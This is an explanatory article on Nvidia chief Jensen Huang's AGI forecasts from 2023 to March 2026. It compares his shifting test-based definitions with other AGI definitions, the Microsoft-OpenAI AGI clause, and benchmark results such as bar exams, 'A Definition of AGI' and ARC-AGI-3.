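# Jensen Huang on AGI: his definitions and forecasts from 2023 to March 2026

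## What does AGI mean, and why does its date depend on the definition?

Jensen Huang co-founded the American chip company Nvidia in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, so he was still in charge when he made his statements about AGI between 2023 and March 2026. Nvidia designs the processors used to train and run many of the largest AI models. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, with about 93% from its data center business, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Interviewers ask Huang about AGI because the companies trying to build it buy their hardware from Nvidia, so he has an unusual view of their plans and a stake in their success.

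Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, but there is no agreed definition. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, describes it as AI that equals or exceeds people on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks", but notes that definitions vary from source to source. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that around the same time Altman told Bloomberg that AGI "has become a very sloppy term".

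### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would push rival countries into an arms race too fast for anyone to control, and he needed a name for machines that could run such an effort without people. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design, as long as they could replace people at jobs such as running a factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle. His definition covered both mental ability and work, and later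 writers have often kept only one of the two.

Few people noticed the paper, and others later came up with the term again. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, where he says he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

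Goertzel did not love the name "AGI". He points out that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means (Legg co-wrote a paper that collects more than 70 definitions of it). But the alternative "strong AI" seemed worse to him. It implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for the view that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The editors mainly wanted a label to distinguish broad systems from the programs of the day, each of which did a single narrow task, and a vague term was good enough for that. The vagueness became a problem when companies and forecasters started treating AGI as a milestone, because a milestone needs a specific threshold.

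### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI fall into three broad groups, based on test performance, the breadth of human cognition, or economic results.

The best-known test dates from 1950, before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing decided that intelligence was too hard to define and proposed a game instead. A machine and a person converse by text, and a human judge reads the exchange. If the judge cannot reliably pick out the machine, the machine counts as intelligent. This kind of definition is attractive because anyone can run the test and see the result.

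The weakness showed up early. Eliza, a chatbot built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, followed mostly fixed rules. Its stock lines, such as "Tell me more", hid its poor grasp of language, and some users were convinced that it understood them. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition, though Kahn notes that it, too, lacked most human mental skills. Developers now rely more on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models) and on exams written for people. These are much harder to pass by bluffing, but the same doubt applies. We assume that a person who passes a bar exam can also do much else, such as remember a client's name next week, but we can't assume this about a machine without checking.

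Legg's later definition belongs to the second family. He told an interviewer in 2025 that he counts a machine as an AGI if it can handle "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", which he called the natural minimum bar. Under this definition, a machine cannot make up for a missing ability by excelling at another, so one that is brilliant at mathematics but cannot learn from its mistakes falls short. Kahn asks which things and which people this means. Two research groups, one at Google DeepMind and one led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, have tried to answer by dividing cognition into ten parts and comparing AI with educated adults on each. In practice, applying a breadth definition still requires tests, but it requires many more of them and none can be skipped.

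The third family of definitions is based on what a machine can do in the economy, regardless of how it works inside. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This has practical appeal, since work is what most people want to know about. But it doesn't specify whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages, or whether "humans" means the average worker or the best specialist in each trade.

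### The $100 billion definition

That vagueness is a bigger problem in a contract than in a charter. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to later technology by determining that the company had reached AGI, so a great deal of money depended on a term that the charter had barely defined.

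In 2023 Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies added a financial definition of AGI. The technology publication The Information reported in December 2024 that they would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

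The word "ability" matters because accounts differ on whether OpenAI's systems had to earn the $100 billion or only be capable of earning it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes the definition as requiring the systems to generate the returns. Kahn compares the $100 billion with OpenAI's reported results for 2025 ($13 billion in revenue, with $8 billion of cash burned) and concludes that the company is nowhere near the target. But a later and more detailed account, The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, describes a different mechanism. OpenAI's board would judge whether its AI was *capable* of producing the profits, and Microsoft would have to approve the method of judging. If that account is right, the test rests on the board's estimate of future earnings, and OpenAI's losses do not settle whether it had met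 the definition.

According to the same account, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as hype and argued for a different economic test, saying the real one would be growth of 10% a year in the world economy. That is much harder to achieve than a profitable product, and no single company could meet the test just by declaring that it had.

The companies then changed who would decide. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI already existed, as opposed to a forecast that it would. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI existed. That arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2026, after the two companies had tied money to AGI for nearly seven years, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of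 OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause is dead, which seems the natural reading.

### What a forecast of AGI has to contain

Suppose someone predicts AGI by 2030. To check the prediction when the year comes, we would need four pieces of information:

- the criterion, or what the AI must do;
- the threshold, or how well it must do it;
- the comparison group, or whose performance it must match or beat;
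- the date.

The definitions above don't say when AGI will arrive, whereas public forecasts often give a date without specifying a criterion, threshold or comparison group. OpenAI's charter gives a criterion (economically valuable work), a loose threshold (outperforming people at most of it) and an even looser comparison group (humans). The profit clause has a precise threshold but replaces the comparison group with a sum of money. Taken alone, it would let one very profitable product count as AGI even if that product could do very few of the things people do.

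A speaker can handle this problem with a conditional forecast of the form "if AGI means X, it will arrive by date Y", without claiming that X is the correct definition. The forecast is only as precise as its description of X, and it does not predict when AGI will arrive under another definition.

An invented example shows how much the date of AGI can depend on the definition. In 2028, a company releases an AI model that takes 40 professional exams in fields such as law, medicine and accounting. It beats the median human candidate on 38 of them, but a candidate at the 90th percentile on only 12. It is at least as good as the median adult at eight out of ten basic mental abilities, but it has poor long-term memory and does not learn from experience, so an office that teaches it a filing rule on Monday has to teach it again on Tuesday. It can outperform people in jobs that account for 30% of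 all wages.

Now let the technology improve. By 2030 a successor beats the 90th-percentile candidate on 37 of the exams. In 2031 engineers fix the memory and learning problems. By 2036, after slow progress on jobs that involve physical work and long projects, AI can outperform people in jobs that account for more than half of all wages. Four observers who agree about every one of these facts could still give four different dates for the arrival of AGI:

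| Criterion | Threshold | Comparison group | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional exams | Better on at least 90% of them | Median candidate | 2028 |
| Professional exams | Better on at least 90% of them | Candidate at the 90th percentile | 2030 |
| Ten basic mental abilities | At least as good on all ten | Median adult | 2031 |
| Paid work | Better in jobs that account for over half of wages | People who hold those jobs | 2036 |

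The 2028 model is AGI in the first row but not in the other three. The first two rows differ only in the comparison group, which moves the date by two years. The first and last rows are eight years apart, with no disagreement about the technology. Conversely, two forecasters who both say "2030" may expect different things to happen, and one could be right while the other is wrong.

Microsoft and its researchers used different standards for AGI in 2023. That March, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper by Microsoft researchers, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Critics accused the researchers of hype, and Altman called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". Under the agreement Microsoft reached with OpenAI the same year, a system would count as AGI only if it could generate about $100 billion in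 profits. The two positions didn't strictly contradict each other, because the paper assessed a range of abilities while the contract set a financial threshold.

People also tend to confuse AGI with artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI smarter than all humans combined. Most researchers treat superintelligence as a separate and much higher threshold. Almost any near date for AGI will seem absurd to someone picturing superintelligence, but may seem cautious to someone picturing AI that does well on exams.

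In 2023 Huang forecast that AI would do well on a set of human tests within five years, which he offered as one definition of AGI. In 2024 he again said AI would pass human tests within five years. In November 2025 he said "we're already there". In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Kahn reports that Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

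## What did Huang forecast in 2023 and 2024?

Huang forecast AGI three times between late November 2023 and mid-March 2024. Each time he said that the forecast depended on how AGI was defined, chose a definition, and predicted that AI would meet it within five years. But his description of the tests, and of how well an AI would have to do on them, changed each time.

### The DealBook Summit, November 2023

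The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Huang on November 29, 2023, at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference. Nvidia's shares had risen about 240% that year, and OpenAI had just fired and reinstated Altman. A machine-made transcript of the interview on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, garbles some words and runs the two speakers together, but the exchange about AGI is easy enough to follow. No earlier forecast of human-level AI by Huang has turned up, but he may well have made one, since Nvidia began work on its first AI supercomputer in 2012.

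Before AGI came up, Sorkin asked Huang whether the technology had ever struck him as dangerous. Huang mostly described its limits. He said AI was very good at perception and at "knee-jerk" reactions, such as recognizing a dog or finishing a sentence, but "we can't reason yet". By reasoning he meant taking a goal, breaking it into steps, laying out the options as a decision tree and finding the path to the best answer. When Sorkin asked how far away that was, Huang said "We'll see" and added that just about everybody was working on it.

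Sorkin then asked whether we would have AGI in ten years. Huang said yes, depending on how you define it. He defined it as software that can take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive" with those of a normal human. He expected AIs to be able to do this "within the next five years".

Huang declined to predict when researchers would solve reasoning, but moments later he gave a date for AGI. Perhaps he thought that tests of basic intelligence don't require much multi-step reasoning, in which case an AI could meet his definition of AGI while lacking the ability he had just said was missing. Or perhaps he expected researchers to solve reasoning within five years but didn't want to commit himself.

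His answer contains everything a checkable forecast needs, but most of it is vague. If a normal person gets 70 out of 100 questions right, an AI that gets 66 is probably "fairly competitive", but it is unclear whether one that gets 58 is. Huang gave no margin and named no tests, so two fair-minded judges could disagree about the same results.

Sorkin then raised a much harder criterion, asking whether such an AI could design the chips that Nvidia was making. Huang agreed that it could, according to Business Insider India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2023). But when Sorkin asked whether Nvidia would still need the same staff, Huang talked about the present. He said that engineers had designed the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, with the help of many AIs, and that none of the company's chips would be possible without AI. Designing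 a chip alone is much harder than helping engineers to design one, because the AI would have to replace whole teams of specialists. Huang's agreement seems too casual to count as a second forecast.

Outside experts doubted Huang's forecast, and one objection concerned his definition of AGI more than his date. In Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out that some AI systems were already competitive with people. Meta's Cicero, for example, played the board game Diplomacy far better than the average human. But developers had tuned such systems for particular tasks. Wirtschafter expected more tuning to bring more gains, but said they would not amount to AGI, which requires the ability to reason and solve problems as people do. Huang's definition does not rule out tuning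 an AI for the tests, so a developer could meet it by preparing a model for each exam, even if the model handled anything new badly.

The computer scientist John Licato said in July 2023 that AI would have to handle visual, auditory and other sensory data to get closer to AGI. He thought "something fully human level" was realistic within ten years, but warned that experts had been predicting this since at least the 1950s. The Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* (2023) set his estimate alongside Huang's. Licato's criterion was much more demanding than Huang's, so both the five-year and ten-year estimates could turn out to be right.

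### Stanford, March 2024

On March 1, 2024, Huang spoke at the economic summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). His interviewer, the economist John Shoven, had sent Huang's staff some questions beforehand, but Huang hadn't looked at them because he wanted to be spontaneous. Shoven asked whether AGI, which he described as "the sort of human level intelligence", was 50 years away or five.

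Huang promised "a very specific answer", but first he talked about what AI still had to learn. He said models needed to learn from video and sound as well as text so that they would understand basic physics, such as that hands don't pass through podiums and that people who step on water fall in. They also needed to reason better, though he was slightly more positive about their reasoning than he had been in November. He said they could pick up common sense from the internet because what people write there already contains a lot of reasoning. But he said "long thinking", by which he meant planning, was something AI was "not good at today".

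Huang used himself as an example. He said he was answering most of Shoven's questions on the spot, without much reasoning, but for a planning problem he would come up with several plans, discard those that made no sense and simulate the rest in his head. ChatGPT replied instantly to everything. Huang wanted to give an AI a problem, let it spend up to $1,000 on the work and get back the best answer it could produce for that money. He predicted "some breakthroughs" in this area but gave no date.

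Huang then turned to AGI and again said that the question was how to define it. He said engineers need a specification, a definition of success and a test. He supposed that AGI meant passing a list of tests, including math, reasoning, history, biology, medical exams, bar exams, the SAT and MCAT admissions tests, and "every single test that you can possibly imagine". If the computer science industry were given that list, he said, "I'm guessing in 5 years time" the industry would do well on all of them.

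Huang presumably meant "every single test" to cover only academic and professional exams, since all his examples were of those kinds. Even so, the standard is strict, because a single exam that AI failed would prove him wrong. He also treated "do well" and "pass" as the same thing, but a candidate can pass a bar exam without doing well on it, and the SAT has no pass mark.

Huang also didn't make clear at Stanford whether a single system had to do well on all the tests. He talked about giving them to "an AI", but then said that "we", the computer science industry, would do well on them. The industry could do that with separate AIs for law, medicine and mathematics, but it would be odd to call a collection of narrow specialists a general intelligence. He probably still had one system in mind, since he had defined AGI at DealBook as a single piece of software.

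Reports of the talk often include an example of what AI could not yet do. In the Reuters report *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, Nellis (2024) wrote that AI could already pass bar exams but still struggled with specialized medical tests such as gastroenterology. SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024) similarly contrasted the bar exams that AI could pass with the highly specialized medical licensing exams that it would pass in as little as five years. Huang does not mention gastroenterology in the transcript, and the weakness he described was long thinking.

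Huang's five-year forecast did not answer Shoven's question, which was about human-level intelligence. If AGI means having human intelligence, "the way you asked it", Huang said, then "I'm not exactly sure how to specify all of your intelligence yet". He said nobody else really knew either, and "therefore it's hard to achieve as an engineer". His answer to Shoven's question was "we're not sure", though he said everyone was trying to make AI better.

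Nellis reported this as a claim that AGI may be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how to describe the workings of the human mind. That is a reasonable inference, but it goes a bit beyond the transcript, where Huang doesn't give a longer timescale or mention a dispute among scientists. SIEPR stayed closer to his words, reporting that he wasn't sure whether AI could mimic the human mind.

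Huang argued that engineers need a specification and a test to know whether they have succeeded. Because nobody can fully specify human intelligence, he reasoned, engineers can't tell when they have built it, and nobody can say when they will. The argument works up to this point, and it is a good reason to refuse to give a date.

But Huang drew the stronger conclusion that human intelligence is hard to *achieve* without a specification, and his own account of AI's history counts against that. At DealBook he had described AlexNet, an image-recognition program that won a major contest in 2012. Programmers used to write out the rules for a task and then check the output. AlexNet's developers instead had it learn from examples of the results they wanted, and it outperformed the programs that computer vision experts had written. The developers never had to specify what makes a dog look like a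 dog, though they still needed a way to check the answers. Researchers would therefore need some sort of test for human-level intelligence but not a detailed specification, and they might build something that has it before anyone can define it.

Huang said only what would follow if someone defined AGI by exam performance. He never claimed that exams were a good measure of general intelligence, though they give engineers the specification and the test they want.

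### The GTC press session, March 2024

Less than three weeks later, on March 19, Huang took questions from reporters at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose. The fullest account is *On-site Interview with Huang Renxun*, a translated report that uses his Chinese name. Its quotations may have been translated from English into Chinese and back, so the exact wording is unreliable.

A reporter reminded Huang of his prediction of AGI within five years, and asked whether the timetable still held and whether he was afraid of AGI. The question left out his condition, and Huang was visibly irritated. "First, let's define AGI," he said. He complained that he specified a standard every time he answered this question, but that "nobody specifies it" when reporting his answer. He told the reporters that his goal was to communicate, whereas "your goal is to figure out what story you want to tell".

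Huang's complaint was fair as far as many headlines were concerned. After DealBook, Business Insider India announced that AGI "will be achieved in five years". After the Stanford talk, Nellis's headline for Reuters kept the condition, but PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO*, based on the Reuters report, had the headline "Artificial General Intelligence Could Be 5 Years Away". Such headlines continued after he complained. Two days after the GTC session, *‘AGI Will be a Reality by 2029’ Says Nvidia’s CEO* (Basheer, 2024) put an unconditional forecast in quotation marks, though none of the fuller accounts of the session reports him using those words.

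He was wrong about the articles, however, because Business Insider India and PYMNTS both explained his definition below the headline. Still, many people read only headlines, and someone who reads "AGI" without a definition will probably think of human-level intelligence. Huang had told Shoven that he wasn't sure about AGI in that sense.

Bu (2024), in *老黄:未来 10 年算力提高 100 万倍,对手芯片免费也比不过英伟达!*, replaced the condition in the Stanford forecast, summarizing it as a prediction that AI would pass the Turing test within five years. The full translation in the same article correctly refers to human tests, such as the bar exam, which a machine could fail even if it passed the Turing test.

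At GTC, Huang used comparisons to explain the kind of agreement he wanted from the reporters about what AGI is. Santa Clara, where Nvidia has its headquarters, is in a definite place. New Year comes at different times in different time zones, yet everyone knows when it has arrived. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported that he also mentioned the huge banners showing visitors that they have reached the convention center. Fudzilla took his point to be that "you know it when you see it", which seems to reverse his reasoning. People can agree that they have reached the convention center because they agree on what and where it is.

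Huang's New Year comparison is useful because the exact time New Year starts depends on the place, and it reaches Sydney many hours before San Francisco. He was treating the definition of AGI in the same way, as something he needed before he could offer a date. The comparison is limited because the time difference between the two cities is known. Nobody knows how long after passing a set of exams an AI would reach human-level intelligence, or whether it would do so at all.

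Huang again offered a definition, saying that if AGI means a set of tests on which a program does very well, "or maybe eight per cent better than most people", he believed "we will get there within five years". His examples included a bar exam, logic tests, economics tests and a pre-medical exam. Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* adds math, reading comprehension and standardized admissions tests. He would not make a prediction without a definition. Digital Watch reports that he found the date harder to predict if AGI means software that thinks independently and becomes sentient. According to Maruccia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence*, he also wanted people to agree on a definition with standardized tests. The translated report includes no answer to the question of whether he was afraid.

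The eight percent figure depends heavily on what "most people" means. If a typical law graduate scores 70 out of 100 on a bar exam, eight percent better is 75.6, or 78 if Huang meant percentage points. If a typical member of the public, who has never studied law, scores 30, eight percent better is 32.4, which is still a clear fail. Most people have never taken a bar exam, but Huang presumably meant people who had prepared for one.

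The accounts also disagree on the number. In the translated report, the program has to score "above 80%" and do better than most people, or even everyone. That is an absolute score, so its difficulty depends on the exam. Fudzilla, Digital Watch and Maruccia all give eight percent, though their wording is so similar that they may share a source. "Eight" and "eighty" are easy to confuse, especially in translation, and eight percent seems more likely. Digital Watch also paraphrases the threshold as beating "almost any human being", which is much harder than beating most people by eight percent.

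### How the threshold and the deadline moved

| Occasion | Tests | Threshold | Comparison group | Five years end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealBook, November 29, 2023 | "A whole bunch" of basic intelligence tests | "Fairly competitive" results | A normal human | November 29, 2028 |
| Stanford, March 1, 2024 | "Every single test" imaginable | Do well, or pass | None given | March 1, 2029 |
| GTC, March 19, 2024 | A set of tests, such as bar and pre-medical exams | Do very well, or maybe 8% better | Most people | March 19, 2029 |

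Between DealBook and GTC, the score Huang required for AGI rose from roughly matching a normal person to beating most people by a modest margin. The range of tests grew from basic intelligence tests to every imaginable test at Stanford, then shrank to an unspecified set at GTC.

Neither the Stanford standard nor the GTC standard is simply harder than the other. Suppose an AI takes 50 exams on which the typical candidate scores 70, and it scores 68 on 45 of them and 40 on the other five. It arguably meets the DealBook standard, since its results are competitive on most of the tests. It fails the Stanford standard because of the five bad results, and it fails the GTC standard because 68 is not better than 70. If it scored 80 on the 45 exams and still scored 40 on the other five, it would still fail the Stanford standard, but it would pass the GTC standard if whoever picked the set left out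 those five exams.

Huang probably had the same rough idea in mind throughout, an AI that does well on the exams people take, and described it a little differently each time. He was speaking off the cuff, with words like "fairly" and "maybe", and he gave no reason for choosing eight percent rather than five or twenty.

Huang restarted the five years with each statement, so the deadline moved by less than four months. The three statements were too close together to tell whether he would always say "five years", which would let him avoid ever being wrong. He may also have taken the number from his interviewers, who mentioned five years before he did in all three conversations. Sorkin talked about the bets Nvidia had to make on the world in five or ten years, Shoven offered a choice between 50 years and five, and the reporter at GTC quoted Huang's earlier forecast back to him.

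Huang never explained why AI would need five years to pass the tests. He came closest earlier in the Stanford interview, when Shoven asked what Nvidia's chips would make possible by March 2029, when the Stanford forecast falls due. Huang replied that the computing capability available for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would grow another millionfold in ten years. At a steady rate, that is about a thousandfold in five years. More computing power would plausibly help AI do better on exams, but Huang didn't make that connection or say how much would be enough. Later in the session, he said "I'm horrible at forecasting", though he was answering an audience member's question about how much more chip manufacturing AI would need.

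None of the three five-year periods has ended yet. Huang declared in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, more than two and a half years before the first period ends. At DealBook and GTC he said "within" five years, which makes five years the latest date. Nellis and SIEPR both reported the Stanford forecast as "in as little as five years", which makes five years the earliest date. If an AI had passed all the tests in 2026, it would have met the "within five years" forecast but arrived sooner than the Stanford forecast allowed.

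## Has AI passed the tests that Huang had in mind?

Well before March 2026, AI had passed several of the exams Huang named. His test criterion counts an AI as AGI if it does well on a set of human tests, and whether AI has met it depends on how strictly we read him. On a weak reading, the AI has to be about as good as an ordinary person on tests of basic intelligence, which is close to what he said at DealBook. On a strong reading, it has to do well on every test that anyone can list, which is close to what he said at Stanford.

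In March 2026, when Huang declared that AGI had arrived, the best models met the weak reading on written exams but did very poorly at simple puzzle games that were new to them. By December 2026 they were finishing those games in fewer moves than a typical human player. The weak reading now looks close to met, although nobody has published a full set of results on memory and learning. AI did not meet the strong reading at either date, and it may never do so if we take Huang's words literally.

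### The bar exam and the gastroenterology exam

When Huang spoke at Stanford in March 2024, Nellis treated the bar exam as something AI could already pass. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, and put this at around the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, another of Huang's examples.

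A score of 298 is a pass in every state that uses the exam, but the 90th percentile has not held up so well. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), the researcher Eric Martínez argued that the figure relied on people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, so as a group they score lower than other candidates. He estimated where GPT-4 would stand among other groups:

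| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay scores, because the graders had not followed the official guidelines. None of this matters much for the weak reading, because GPT-4 is about average overall even in the bottom row, which compares it only with people who had passed the bar. It matters more for the standard Huang gave at GTC, where he suggested that the AI should do about eight percent better than most people. GPT-4 fell short of that standard if "most people" means newly qualified lawyers.

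AI took longer to pass gastroenterology tests. Suchman, Garg and Trindade (2023) gave ChatGPT the American College of Gastroenterology's 2021 and 2022 self-assessment tests, which doctors use to prepare for their specialist board exam. They dropped the questions that needed an image, which left 455. The pass mark was 70%, and ChatGPT failed with both GPT-3.5 (65.1%) and GPT-4 (62.4%). The newer model, GPT-4, scored slightly lower, but with 455 questions a gap that small could easily be chance.

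A year or so later, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2024) tried newer models on 300 board-style gastroenterology questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 74.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 73.7%. If those questions were about as hard as the college's own, both models would have passed, more than four years before Huang's Stanford deadline. The pass would have been narrow, though, and Huang also talked about doing "well". Their makers have replaced both 2024 models several times since, so it would be surprising if the leading models of 2026 still had trouble with this exam.

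### Comparing AI with a well-educated adult

Professional exams suit AI unusually well because they mostly test knowledge that people have written down. Psychologists' tests of basic intelligence cover much more, such as remembering a story the next day or working out an unstated rule by trial and error.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover that wider range in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results by looking at which scores tend to rise and fall together. They took ten broad abilities from it, split them into narrower ones, and adapted the kinds of tasks that psychologists set for people. Each broad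 ability is worth 10 points, and an AI that gets all 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
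| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, and none for storing long-term memories. It failed memory tasks that most people find easy, such as naming someone they met yesterday or laying out a balance sheet to a standard they discussed with a colleague earlier in the week. In on-the-spot reasoning, it lost a point on a card-sorting test in which the player must infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It also lost points for making up facts, which the scheme counts as a failure to retrieve memories accurately.

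An ordinary person would also score below 100% on this test, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it is 57% of the way to matching one. Someone who has forgotten calculus loses two points, and the sample questions on general knowledge cover the goals of the Congress of Vienna and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents mastery of everything they test, which is more than having a college degree. They give no average score for real people, so we can't tell from the total whether GPT-5 was "fairly competitive" with a normal human, as Huang put it. The scores for individual abilities are more useful, since they show that GPT-5 was clearly ahead of most adults in mathematics but far behind nearly all of them in remembering things from a week earlier.

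GPT-5's total also depends on how the ten scores are weighted and combined. *A Definition of AGI* gives all ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but says other weights would be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%. If storing memories didn't count at all, GPT-5 would rise to 63%. And if we took the geometric mean of the ten scores (multiply them together and take the tenth root) instead of adding them up, GPT-5 would get zero, because one of the ten is zero. That seems very harsh, but Hendrycks and colleagues do compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still suffer from a kind of amnesia.

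*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, makes a related complaint. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities long before anyone wanted to judge AI, so a company can't change it to suit its product. But whoever runs the test still has to decide how to adapt each task for a machine, how to combine the results, and what the machine may use as memory, which has turned out to matter a great deal.

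A chatbot can answer questions about a document pasted in an hour ago, which most users would call remembering, because the whole document is still in its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of working memory to make up for missing long-term memory a "capability contortion". They argue that it is inefficient and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They consider looking facts up in a database another contortion, which hides both unreliable recall and the absence of any lasting record of experience.

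Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that no AI was likely to score 100% within a year. Nobody seems to have checked whether they were right. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we have no scores from their framework for the models that were current when Huang made his declaration, or for today's.

### Comparing AI with a sample of adults

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to fill the gap in human data. They too divide cognition into ten parts, though not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what you know and monitoring your own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, need several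 of these faculties at once. The paper is dated March 16, 2026, days before the podcast with Huang's declaration came out.

In their procedure, testers first give the AI many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished high school. Finally, they calculate what share of those adults the AI outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten figures as a profile.

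This is much closer to Huang's "normal human" than a well-educated adult who has mastered everything is. Kahn reports that to count as AGI, an AI would need to match the median person on all ten faculties. In the paper itself, Burnell and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that such a system would probably do well in many real-world settings, and that one below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in some.

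Most people wouldn't match the median on all ten faculties, because everyone has strengths and weaknesses. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 (and followed a bell curve), only about one adult in eleven would be above the median on all ten. An AI could therefore be "fairly competitive" with a normal human in Huang's sense and still fail this standard.

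For now the framework is only a proposal. The three profiles in the paper describe invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce a real profile. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes to outside researchers who could help fill such gaps.

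### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in the same month as Huang's declaration, comes closest to testing basic intelligence apart from knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In each game, the player sees a grid of colored cells and has a few possible moves but no instructions, so it has to experiment to learn what the moves do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so the games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist or that some of them move on purpose.

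The foundation recruited members of the public to try the games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game. A typical person would not solve them all, though many games had six or more successful players out of ten.

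The score depends on how few moves the AI takes as well as on whether it finishes. If a typical successful human takes *h* moves to finish a level and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes get through the first one by luck.

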